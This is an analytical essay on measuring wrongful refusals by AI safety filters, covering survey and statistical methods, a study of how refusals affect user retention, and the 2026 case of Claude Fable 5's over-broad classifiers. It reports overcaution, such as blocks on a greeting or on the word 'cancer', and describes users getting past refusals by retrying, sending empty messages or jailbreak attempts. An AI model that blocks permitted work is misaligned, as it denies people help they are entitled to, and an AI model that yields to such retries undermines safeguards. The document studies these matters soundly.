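People who have never used a chatbot have no refusals to report, so leaving them out doesn't distort today's false positive rate. But a filter tuned on data from current users may work badly for people who start using chatbots later. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 survey in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. That share has probably fallen since. Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 94 regular users of chatbots and 136 people who rarely or never used them. Women were 30% less likely than men to be regular users, and people in rural areas were 40% less likely than those in cities.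 People without a two-year degree were nearly three times less likely to be regular users than those with professional degrees.

The two groups also wanted help with different things. Those who rarely or never used chatbots were over four times as likely to name physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to name caring for others. Questions about caring can easily resemble the ones filters are meant to block, as with the man who asked about a dangerous dose of a sedative. If few carers use a chatbot, its developer will receive few reports of such blocks and have few examples in its logs, so aggregate statistics would largely miss the problem too.

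Zhou and colleagues interviewed 23 people who rarely or never used chatbots and found that many wanted to learn but had nobody to teach them. Someone in this position who finally tries a chatbot may be particularly likely to think a refusal is their own fault, and so never report it.

Research panels don't easily fill this gap. Zhou and colleagues report that only 5% of American online crowdworkers had never used a chatbot, compared with the 66% of all Americans who had never used ChatGPT. Much of the evidence about refusals and donation comes from such crowdworkers. Zheng and colleagues, Karnam and colleagues, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues all recruited participants through Prolific. These people are used to filling in online forms for small payments, so they may report much more often than the general public.

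## Ways to measure despite self-selection

A developer can question its own users instead of relying on crowdworkers or on people who choose to complain. When a filter blocks a request, the app could ask one affected user in 50, picked at random, whether the request was harmless and what it was for. Because the choice is random, a programmer whose request was blocked would be as likely to be asked as a carer. Users wouldn't have to find a form or remember the details later, and they would see the question before they had much chance to leave the service.

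But people can ignore the question. Suppose the app asks 1,000 blocked users, 600 of whom had made a harmless request. If 30% of those 600 answer, and 10% of the other 400, the developer receives 180 answers that the block was wrong and 40 that it was right. From these answers, the developer would estimate that 82% of the blocks were wrong, although the true figure is 60%. Without any assumption about the 780 people who didn't answer, the developer can conclude only that between 18% and 96% of the blocks were wrong.

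The random survey is still better than an open invitation. Under Meng's identity, the same correlation between responding and the outcome produces about five times as much error in the estimate when 1% of users respond as when 22% do.

To reduce the error further, the developer could pick 100 of the 780 silent users at random and offer them money to answer. If all 100 answered, about 54 would call the block wrong, and combining the two groups would bring the estimate back to 60%. In practice some would still decline, as most of the Character.AI users did when offered $20 for their chats.

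Even if every user responded, the survey would measure only what users think of blocks that the software can detect. A vague answer that hides a refusal wouldn't trigger the survey, and someone planning a break-in would probably call their request harmless. The survey should therefore ask users for permission to show the conversation to a reviewer.

### Weighting to known user shares

If a survey reaches too many programmers, the developer can count each programmer's answer for less. This requires knowing each group's true share of users. Suppose that programmers are 10% of users but half of the 1,000 people who answer, and that 4% of the programmers and 1% of the others report a wrongful refusal. The raw rate is 2.5%. Weighting each programmer's answer by 0.2 and everyone else's by 1.8 gives

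0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.3%.

Weighting corrects the mix of groups but not the selection within each group. If non-programmers who were refused are twice as likely to answer as other non-programmers, the 1% refusal rate reported by non-programmers is already about double the true rate, and weighting gives it more influence on the overall estimate. This kind of selection is why the Facebook vaccination survey remained badly wrong after weighting by age and gender. A developer also can't weight by traits it doesn't know. It may know a user's country and subscription, but it usually doesn't know their profession.

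Weighting also becomes less reliable when a group is much rarer in the panel than in the public. Zhou and colleagues put non-users of chatbots at 5% of crowdworkers and 66% of the public. At those rates, a researcher with a panel of 1,000 crowdworkers would have to count each of the 50 non-users about 37 times as heavily as each user to match the public. The weighted panel would be only about as informative as a random sample of 110 people. The 50 non-users also do online tasks for money, so they may not resemble other people who avoid chatbots.

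Weighting complaints is less useful than weighting survey answers. If a developer weights complaints so that programmers file 10% of them, programmers will appear to suffer 10% of the wrongful refusals, regardless of their actual share.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman's selection model is meant to correct for unmeasured differences between people who take part and people who don't. It requires some information about both groups. One equation predicts who takes part, and a second predicts the outcome, such as well-being, among those who do.

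In the first equation, each person gets a score *z* from known traits, and takes part if *z* plus an unmeasured push is above zero. Someone with a high score needs little push. Someone with a low score who takes part anyway must have had a strong one, perhaps a grievance. If that push is related to the outcome, participants' outcomes will differ from those that their known traits predict. Assuming that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve, the average difference is

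*c* × φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, Φ is the probability of taking part, and *c* measures how strongly the push and the outcome are related. The fraction is about 2.1 for someone with a 5% chance of taking part and 0.8 for someone with a 50% chance. The researcher adds it to the second equation as another variable and estimates *c* from the data.

Zhang and colleagues applied this model to their donated Character.AI chats, predicting donation from age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the site. In the model's usual form, their estimate implies that being single would raise a 21% chance of donating to about 31%.

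Their correction is weak, however, because the equation for well-being includes the same traits as the equation for donation. A reliable correction usually requires a variable that affects whether people donate but not the outcome. Without one, the model can separate selection from the ordinary effects of age or relationship status only by relying on the assumed bell curve, which nobody can check for people who didn't donate. The donation equation also omits intensity of use and willingness to confide in chatbots, although both predicted donation in the paper's other analysis.

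Researchers could create the missing variable by offering a random half of participants $5 and the other half $20. The offer would change who donated without changing how they had felt beforehand. A chatbot developer could also make its report button more prominent for a random half of users. The button's size wouldn't affect the filter's mistakes, so any difference between the two sets of reports would show how the mix of reports changes when less determined users take part. The developer could randomize survey reminders in the same way.

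Neither weighting nor Heckman's model can recover information about people who had no chance of taking part, such as those who never learned that a hidden safeguard had limited their answers. These methods also can't establish whether a refusal was wrong. If participants mistake a deliberate block for an error, the results will include that mistake even if the sample is perfectly weighted.

### Duplicate reports of the same fault

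Cities face a similar problem with reports of fallen trees. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few fallen trees or few people who report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates the two explanations without knowing how many trees fell. The first report of a tree shows that it has fallen, and later reports from other people show how quickly residents report it.

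The researchers start counting after the first report and stop when the city inspects or works on the tree, or after a fixed period. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the best estimate of that rate is

reporting rate = duplicate reports / total time observed.

For example, if 100 fallen branches draw 50 further reports while the city observes each for an average of ten days, the rate is 50 / 1,000, or 0.05 reports per branch per day. The average wait for a first report is 1 / 0.05 = 20 days. A branch that lies for 30 days has about a 22% chance (e^(−0.05 × 30)) of never being reported. Including the first report would exaggerate the rate, because a branch enters the data only if somebody reports it.

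Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees and more than 900,000 reports to two city departments in Chicago. For a hazardous tree of the same size, condition and risk, the estimated wait for a report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For a typical problem with roots or pavements, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. New York neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more graduates tended to report faster. A simpler measure, the number of incidents per tree, was slightly lower where people reported faster, so using it to compare reporting would have given very different results.

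The simple model didn't fit the data perfectly, so the researchers added a separate probability that an incident draws no further reports during the observation period, which was about 66% in New York. They also checked their results using storms, for which the city knew roughly when trees had fallen.

Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat, and a wrongful refusal is usually private too. But many users can encounter the same filter fault, such as a classifier reacting to the word "token" in harmless code, and the researchers suggest software bug reports as another use for the method. To use it, a developer would have to group reports by fault, remove repeats from the same user and record when it fixed each fault.

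Public trackers would still break the assumption of independence. Someone who finds an existing issue may not file another, which lowers the estimated rate, while a popular post can raise it. The result is also a rate per fault, not per affected person. If a fault affects 1,000 people a day and 0.1% of them report it, the developer gets one report a day. It gets the same number if a fault affects ten people a day and 10% of them report it. The developer would need its logs to tell the two faults apart.

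### The overlap of two sources

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and counting how many tagged fish appear in a second catch. A small overlap suggests a large population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists software faults among the things people have counted this way. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the equivalent for factory inspections, which is to count the defects found by only the first inspector, by only the second, and by both.

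Suppose that a developer finds 200 faults in its filter through user reports and 150 by sampling its logs, and that 30 appear in both lists. Reports therefore found 30 of the 150 faults in the log sample, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all faults, the total is

200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000.

The developer has found 320 different faults, so about 680 remain unknown. Sampling error alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 700 to 1,300, and matching errors add more uncertainty. If staff fail to recognise ten of the 30 shared faults as the same, the estimated total rises to 1,500.

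The calculation assumes that the set of faults doesn't change between the two searches, so an update to the filter could make the estimate inaccurate. It also assumes that finding a fault through one source doesn't change its chance of turning up in the other, which *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) calls a common assumption when there are two samples. This second assumption is unlikely to hold for filter faults, because a fault that affects thousands of people will probably appear in both lists, while one that affects three people will probably appear in neither.

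The same counts could easily arise if there were 2,000 faults:

| | Common faults | Rare faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in the filter | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Found through reports | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found through log sampling | 49 | 101 | 150 |
| Found through both | about 24 | about 6 | 30 |

Here the sources are independent among the common faults and among the rare ones, but combining the two groups halves the estimate. The estimate can also be too high if log reviewers skip faults that users have already reported, because this shrinks the overlap.

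#### Counting wrongful blocks instead of faults

A developer can avoid much of this problem by counting wrongful blocks rather than the faults that cause them. In a random sample of blocked requests, every wrongful block has the same chance of selection whether or not the user complained, so selective reporting can't make the sources dependent.

In the earlier example of programmers and other users, 20,000 wrongful refusals drew 290 reports. If reviewers found 1,000 of those refusals by random sampling, about 100 would be from programmers, who would have reported ten. Other users would have reported four or five of the remaining 900. The developer could conclude that programmers report about 10% of wrongful refusals and other users about 0.5%. With so few reports, though, the second rate might be 0.2% or 1%.

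The random sample already gives the total number of wrongful blocks, so the overlap adds each group's reporting rate, which Dai and colleagues' test needs but lacks. To use the overlap, the developer must match each report to its original request, and reviewers still decide which blocks count as wrongful.

No published work appears to apply either the duplicate-report or the two-source method to AI refusals, but a related statistical method has been used in AI testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a system's next output will contain a kind of failure that testers haven't seen.

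Li and colleagues build on the Good-Turing estimator, which uses the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 25 of 500 randomly sampled wrongful blocks each show a fault that appears nowhere else in the sample, the chance that the next wrongful block reveals a new fault is about 25 / 500, or 5%. Their method calculates an upper limit on this kind of risk that stays valid however often the developer checks it, and they tried it on records of real coding agents. The method requires tasks drawn at random, or with a known adjustment, from the uses the system will have, so volunteered complaints wouldn't be suitable.

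### Refusals and answers to the same prompt

Logs record whether users continue a conversation or stop, even if they neither complain nor answer surveys. *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) uses this data to estimate how much a refusal reduces the chance that a user continues.

Simply comparing how often users continue after refusals and after answers would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts often stop early whatever the model replies. With the model Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to about 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for differences between the prompts.

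RAW relies on the randomness in how language models choose words. In ten conversations, GPT-4-Turbo received an identically worded request for an episode based on Disney's *Encanto* in which a character hypnotises her cousin. It refused nine times and answered once. If chance decided which conversations got the refusal, the difference in what users did next is due to the refusal.

#### What RAW estimates and assumes

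The quantity that RAW estimates, its estimand, is

E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *T* = 1].

*T* is 1 if the model's first reply was a refusal. *Y*(1) records whether the user would send another message after a refusal, and *Y*(0) whether the same user would do so after an answer. The average covers only conversations in which the model refused. A result of −10 points means that for every 100 such conversations, ten more would have continued if the model had answered.

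Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same conversation, so the estimate depends on four assumptions:

- Apart from the prompt's content and its risk score, nothing affects both the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user continues.
- Every prompt in the comparison could have drawn either a refusal or an answer.
- What happens in one conversation doesn't affect another.
- All refusals count as the same treatment, whatever their wording.

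Kireyev kept only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above 0.01 for risk, and used a language model to label the replies as refusals or answers. Statistical models then used each prompt's embedding and risk score to predict how likely the user was to continue and how likely the AI was to refuse. For one of the refused *Encanto* requests, they predicted a 29% chance that the user would have continued after an answer. The user left, so the conversation counted as a loss of 29 percentage points. Kireyev used answered conversations with similar prompts to correct errors in these predictions, and checked the results against three other estimates, two of which directly paired similar conversations.

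#### Results for 15 models

The data were 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, drawn from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Four models appear in two collections of conversations, which makes 19 combinations of model and collection, or "cells". Thirteen cells had at least 500 refusals and passed two further precision tests. "Risky" below means a WildChat sample in which Kireyev included only prompts above the risk threshold.

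| Model and data | Change in users continuing (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 (risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 (risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (general WildChat) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
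| GPT-4o (risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini (risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini (general WildChat) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b without chat training (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven cells, refusals reduced the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six results are compatible with no effect, but their precision varies. The interval for GPT-4.1 mini nearly rules out a loss of more than one point, while the interval for GPT-4o mini's risky sample allows for a loss of 11. GPT-4o's two results differ, so the effect of a refusal seems to depend partly on who is using the model and for what.

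Some of these cells are less precise than the label "precise" suggests. Kireyev included only cells whose intervals were at most 12 points wide, but calculated those widths as if every conversation came from a different person. The intervals in the table account for repeat users where the data identify them, and four of them are wider than 12 points.

#### The users who kept trying

The interval for GPT-3.5-turbo includes zero, so chance could explain its positive result, which seems to suggest that refusals encouraged people to continue. Kireyev also examined what users sent after a refusal, and 78% of the messages with any text repeated the refused request or pushed harder for it. Jailbreak attempts made up 17.3% of these messages, compared with 4.6% after an answer.

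Empty messages are a better explanation for this cell's difference than the 78%, which was almost the same for all 13 cells together. They made up 41% of users' next messages after a refusal in this cell, and at most 5.5% in any other. Sending an empty message made the model try again, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, a separate matched estimate fell from +7.0 points to +1.9, with an interval of −3.5 to +7.3. The apparent gain therefore came largely from persistent people retrying, not from people happy with a refusal.

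Retrying also complicates the negative results. In the three largest risky samples, both conversations came from the same user in 77% to 84% of the matched pairs. Someone might paste a prompt, get a refusal, open a new conversation and paste it again. If the model answers the second time and the user continues there, RAW records the first conversation as a loss, although the user has stayed with the chatbot. This breaks the assumption that conversations don't affect each other. The estimated losses for the two GPT-4-Turbo versions became larger when Kireyev paired different users, but the prompts in those pairs were also less alike.

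The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Kireyev repeated the analysis with labels from another model, WildGuard. Most of the larger losses remained, but Vicuna-13b's loss was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. WildGuard labeled 82% of GPT-4o mini's supposed refusals in general traffic as answers.

#### What RAW can't measure

The newest model in the study, GPT-4.1 mini, dates from April 2025, and the oldest conversations are from 2023. People may react differently to current systems, especially those that pass a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. The users were often enthusiasts and testers, so Kireyev warns against assuming these effects would be the same size in ordinary consumer products. A company can instead run the method on its own logs, and labelling the refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

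RAW would probably work poorly for blocks by an input classifier. If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, it treats identical prompts the same way, which leaves nothing to compare. Kireyev had a similar problem with Llama-2-13b-chat, so the strictest systems may be the hardest to study this way. That model refused 68% of its risky prompts, and did so too predictably for the estimate to be precise enough to include among the 13.

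RAW also measures the loss from refusals without separating wrongful refusals from justified ones. Kireyev selected the prompts because they looked risky, and a user who leaves after being refused bomb-making instructions counts as a loss in the same way as a nurse who leaves after being refused an answer to a harmless question. Measuring the loss from wrongful refusals would require labeling the refused prompts and repeating the analysis on the harmless ones.

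## How the false alarms of Claude Fable 5 were reported and reduced

Outsiders don't have the data to apply these methods to Claude Fable 5. But between June and September 2026, Anthropic published several figures on how often the model's safeguards were triggered, and users posted the cases that had annoyed them. We can therefore compare the two kinds of evidence at each stage.

### The launch figure and the first complaints

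When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, the model's safeguards sent requests to Opus 4.8 if a classifier linked them to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic told users that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It admitted that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner, and it had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to go to Opus 4.8.

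The 5% covers every session with a fallback, justified or not, so it isn't a false positive rate. Anthropic didn't break the 5% down by topic or type of user.

Users began complaining almost at once, and Claburn (2026) collected several of their reports for The Register, a technology news site, in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported on Claude Code's issue tracker that the classifier fired on the first turn of practically every session on his account, including one in which he typed only "hello!".

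Famulare's fallback rate of close to 100% is consistent with Anthropic's average. With the same number of sessions per user, if 1% of users had a fallback in every session and the rest had fallbacks in 3% of theirs, the average would be about 4%.

Famulare's report included the product, the exact input, and the fact that no tool calls or file contents were involved. An engineer could have used these details to start investigating, but Famulare couldn't find the cause himself. The classifiers also check a user's stored memory, and he works on disease, so notes about his work might have set off the biology filter. That is a guess, and Anthropic does not appear to have published an explanation.

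Other users reported that Fable 5 refused to edit the résumé of an "Application Security Architect" and that ordinary messages were blocked. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, complained that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Someone else filed a feature request to use Fable 5 for laboratory management software unrelated to research.

These complaints describe different kinds of error. The block on "hello!" was clearly a mistake, but Anthropic had probably accepted blocks like the one on "cancer" in advance, since it intended most biology requests to fall back. The laboratory user was in effect asking for a narrower policy.

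Individual complaints could also easily get lost. GitHub numbers a project's entries in order, and the ones Claburn cites run from #66587 to #67062, so people opened about 475 entries, on all sorts of subjects, in less than two days.

Some of the most useful early evidence came from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. He told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. As a specialist, he could name the kinds of task that failed and judge that they were routine, but his account doesn't show how often other defenders had the same trouble.

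The Register asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals and got no immediate answer. A spokesperson later acknowledged that the safeguards were too strict.

### Tests by outsiders

Independent testers reported how often the safeguards triggered on a known set of prompts, which neither the company's average nor the complaints showed. They ran into the safeguards while trying to measure the model's abilities, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives several of their results.

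| Tester or test | Material | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | A combination of ten tests, mostly of economically useful work | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks that a model carries out with software | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI | Questions on biology and cybersecurity | Nearly 100% |

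These rates are all consistent with "less than 5% of sessions", because tests contain far more science than ordinary use does. But they show that the 5% figure was of little use to a biologist or a security professional.

Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the test. The same change in scoring lowered the model's overall result on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a customer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the refusals.

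The 35% for Agents' Last Exam is harder to interpret. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% in total. If *d* is the share of tasks that Opus took over, then

22.8 × (1 − *d*) + 17.6 × *d* = 22.0,

which gives a share of about 15%. The 35% may include something besides the diverted tasks, or the total may not be a simple average.

Testers had trouble identifying the fallbacks. Anthropic had promised to tell users about each one, but Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, and Famulare called it a "silent switch".

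Anthropic also required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false alarms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its reasoning tests secret, declined to run its verified tests under that rule.

### The hidden safeguard

One safeguard produced no fallback. If a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, for instance by building the systems that train them, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, this safeguard was described on page 13 of the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release.

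The system card, which Willison quoted at length, listed three methods Anthropic could use: altering the prompt, applying steering vectors (patterns added to the model's internal activity to shift its answers), and retraining a small part of the model.

The affected users couldn't recognise the error and report it, so the protests came from people who had read the system card or heard about it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected, as Goldman reported, that Anthropic would go on using its best model for advanced AI research while sabotaging others who tried. These critics objected to the concealment, so they didn't have to show that the safeguard had ever misfired. Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect only about 0.03% of traffic didn't address their objection.

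Anthropic reversed its decision and apologised the day after the launch. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that an attacker who can see each block can keep changing a request until it is no longer blocked, so a visible filter has to be robust against such attempts. An invisible filter can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. The company therefore warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

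The critics had probably raised the false positive rate, but users could now see each fallback and dispute it through the company's feedback channels. Any rise in complaints about this safeguard would have been hard to interpret, because nobody could recognise the error before fallbacks were visible.

Making the safeguards visible also helped with measurement. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, one user pointed out that people could now sort their test results by the model that had answered. Another user complained that Fable 5 failed to complete a security review it had suggested itself.

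### Suspension and a stricter filter

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government placed it under export controls. The government had learned of the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

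Claude Fable 5 came back with the retrained classifier, which flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for that increase. It probably had the data to estimate one, because under its 30-day storage rule, requests from June 9 to 12 should still have been on its servers at the end of the month. Anthropic could have run the old and new classifiers on those requests to count the extra ones the new classifier flagged, then had reviewers label a sample to estimate how many were harmless.

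The report that led to the filter change described a missed request rather than a false alarm. The Amazon researchers had documented a method that others could reproduce, as Famulare had with his greeting. But their report also led to a government order that took the product off the market, so its influence is weak evidence of how much effect a well-documented false alarm would have.

In July, Anthropic released Opus 5, which fell back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Some frustrated users presumably moved to Opus 5. If complaints about Fable 5 dropped afterwards, that might have been because fewer security professionals were using it.

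### The August update for biology

On August 7, Anthropic announced that a new classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. It expected the change to help most with everyday health questions and biology education. Fable 5 would still pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which was now Opus 5.

The figure refers to biology fallbacks, so its effect on a product's total depends on how many of that product's fallbacks were about biology:

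fall in all fallbacks = 85% × biology's share of them

If biology made up 80% of fallbacks in a chat app, total fallbacks would fall by 68%. If it made up 10% in a programming tool, the total would fall by only 8.5%, and most users would hardly notice. These shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that other fallbacks stay the same.

An 85% fall in fallbacks also isn't necessarily an 85% fall in false alarms. Suppose that 100 biology requests used to fall back, that Anthropic still wants to block ten of them, and that the new classifier blocks 15. If those 15 include all ten, false alarms fell from 90 to five, or by about 94%.

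| | All ten still blocked | Four of the ten now missed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks | 10 | 6 |
| False alarms | 5, down from 90 | 9, down from 90 |
| Fall in false alarms | 94% | 90% |
| Share of risky requests missed | 0% | 40% |

Both filters reduce fallbacks by 85%, but one is far more dangerous, and a reader would need their miss rates to tell which. Anthropic gave no miss rate for the new classifier, confirming only that it would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

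Complaints would be a poor check on the 85% figure, because the people most likely to complain may have benefited least from the update. Fable 5 can now usually answer someone who wants to understand a blood test, but a virologist still can't use it for much professional work. If professional biologists file most of the biology complaints, the number of complaints might barely change even if fallbacks fall sharply. A complaint from mid-August might also be about the old classifier, because the update reached Anthropic's own apps and platform on August 6 but was due only later on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's help page.

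User reports may have influenced when or how Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards, but the company didn't need them to start. It already knew that the safeguards blocked harmless questions, and it had promised at launch to narrow them as soon as it could. Unutmaz's complaint about "cancer" was an example of a problem that the company had created deliberately. Anthropic credits the changes to experts' comments, though it invites users to keep sending feedback.

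### The September cut in cybersecurity

Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 as Anthropic's newest general model on September 1. MacRumors (2026) reported that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives with it. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* also describes a 60% reduction in false positives. But Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* says some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, which would include correct blocks as well as false positives.

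Axios also listed the 85% cut for biology among Fable 5.1's improvements. This appears to be the same cut as August's, because Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

The difference between interventions and false positives matters because Anthropic had changed its rules as well as its classifier. Finding vulnerabilities was one of the ambiguous tasks that Anthropic had intended Fable 5 to block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form programmers write. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled binaries, the form computers run, because attackers often have only the binary.

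Suppose Fable 5 blocked 100 cybersecurity requests, of which 30 were searches for flaws in source code, 50 were ordinary defensive work and 20 were harmful. A new rule allowing the source-code searches would remove 30 blocks without making the classifier more accurate. If better training then removed 30 of the 50 blocks on defensive work, total blocks would have fallen by 60%, with half of that drop due to the new rule. Anthropic does not appear to have published the real split between rule changes and better training.

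The company's use of "false positive" also changed between the two updates. In August, it applied the term to harmless requests inside the safety margin. The September system card defined false positives as uses that the classifier isn't intended to block, and mentioned the margin separately. Under the later definition, Fable 5.1 can have a wide margin and few false positives, even if users find many of its blocks mistaken.

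The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, before the July classifier increased the flags on harmless code. If the 60% cut were instead measured against the filter as it stood in August, the improvement since June would be smaller. For example, if July's change had raised false alarms by half, a later cut of 60% would leave 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 of the original number, a fall of 40%.

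#### How Anthropic checked the new filter

To measure how often its classifiers blocked defensive work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than the classifiers for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. For vulnerability searches, the company used traffic that its monitoring had picked out, again with a model as the grader.

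People who used Opus for security work may have made different requests than people who chose Fable 5. A sample of cybersecurity traffic also wouldn't normally contain a greeting or a question about cancer, so Famulare's problem could persist without affecting the result.

The card also reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. That result concerns refusals the model writes, but most complaints about Fable 5 were about its classifiers.

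Anthropic says the new classifier blocks some tasks less often, including incident response, which Lee had mentioned in June. This suggests that he had identified a real and fairly common fault. It doesn't show that his remarks led to the fix, since incident response is an obvious thing to look for in a sample of defensive work.

Unlike the August announcement, the system card includes a test of misses. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's own collection of harmful cybersecurity examples. This is somewhat reassuring, but even a perfect score on 1,000 examples would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.3% on similar requests. It also wouldn't measure the miss rate on real traffic, where attackers try wordings that the collection may not contain.

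### Paying for a blocked request

According to Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, users pay for a request blocked before any output if the block falls under biology, distillation or language-model development, but not if it falls under cybersecurity. When a block interrupts an answer, the user pays for the input and any output already written, and an answer from the fallback model costs extra, minus a credit for some of the repeated processing.

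Anthropic's charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An attacker who sends thousands of variations to find a gap in the filter would notice the cost.

Because blocked requests are billed, an honest user who rewords a request to find out what set off the filter would pay for each attempt. At $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words), a biology request with 50,000 tokens of attached papers costs 50 cents. Ten blocked rewordings would cost $5, before any discount for repeated text. The billing rule therefore discourages testing that would make a user's report more useful.

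The help page describes the charged categories as those with the lowest false positive rates, so Anthropic must believe that its cybersecurity classifier has a higher rate than the others, even after the September cut. Language-model development is now among the categories with the lowest rates, although the company warned in June of more false alarms there. Either that classifier improved over the summer or the increase was never large, and without figures we can't tell which.

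### Which evidence led to the changes

Outside influence is clearest in the cases of the hidden safeguard and the July classifier, though neither change began with a user reporting a wrongful refusal. Anthropic stopped hiding the safeguard because of public anger about a written policy, and it made the classifier stricter because of the bypass report. By Anthropic's account, both changes increased false alarms.

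It is harder to tell what led to the cuts of August and September. Before the first complaint, Anthropic had promised to reduce false positives, and it checked its progress with tests and traffic samples. But it had also repeatedly asked for reports, and it says on its help page that they help it narrow the safeguards. Engineers may have used the complaints to decide which harmless requests to describe in the classifier's rules, or managers may have put more people on the problem because of them. Anthropic could have published the same announcements whether it was responding to complaints or doing work it had already planned.

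Lost business may also have contributed to the September changes, which Axios presented as an effort to keep customers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A developer can see customers leave without receiving any report from them.

Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports of false alarms it received about Fable 5, how many its reviewers upheld, or which changes they led to. It already publishes how many users appeal account bans and how many appeals succeed, so a similar count for blocked requests seems feasible. It would also have to record how it first learned of each fault, to show that reports did more than confirm what the traffic samples revealed. For example, if Anthropic first learned of the fault behind the "hello!" false alarm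 from a user's report, that would be good evidence for collecting such reports.
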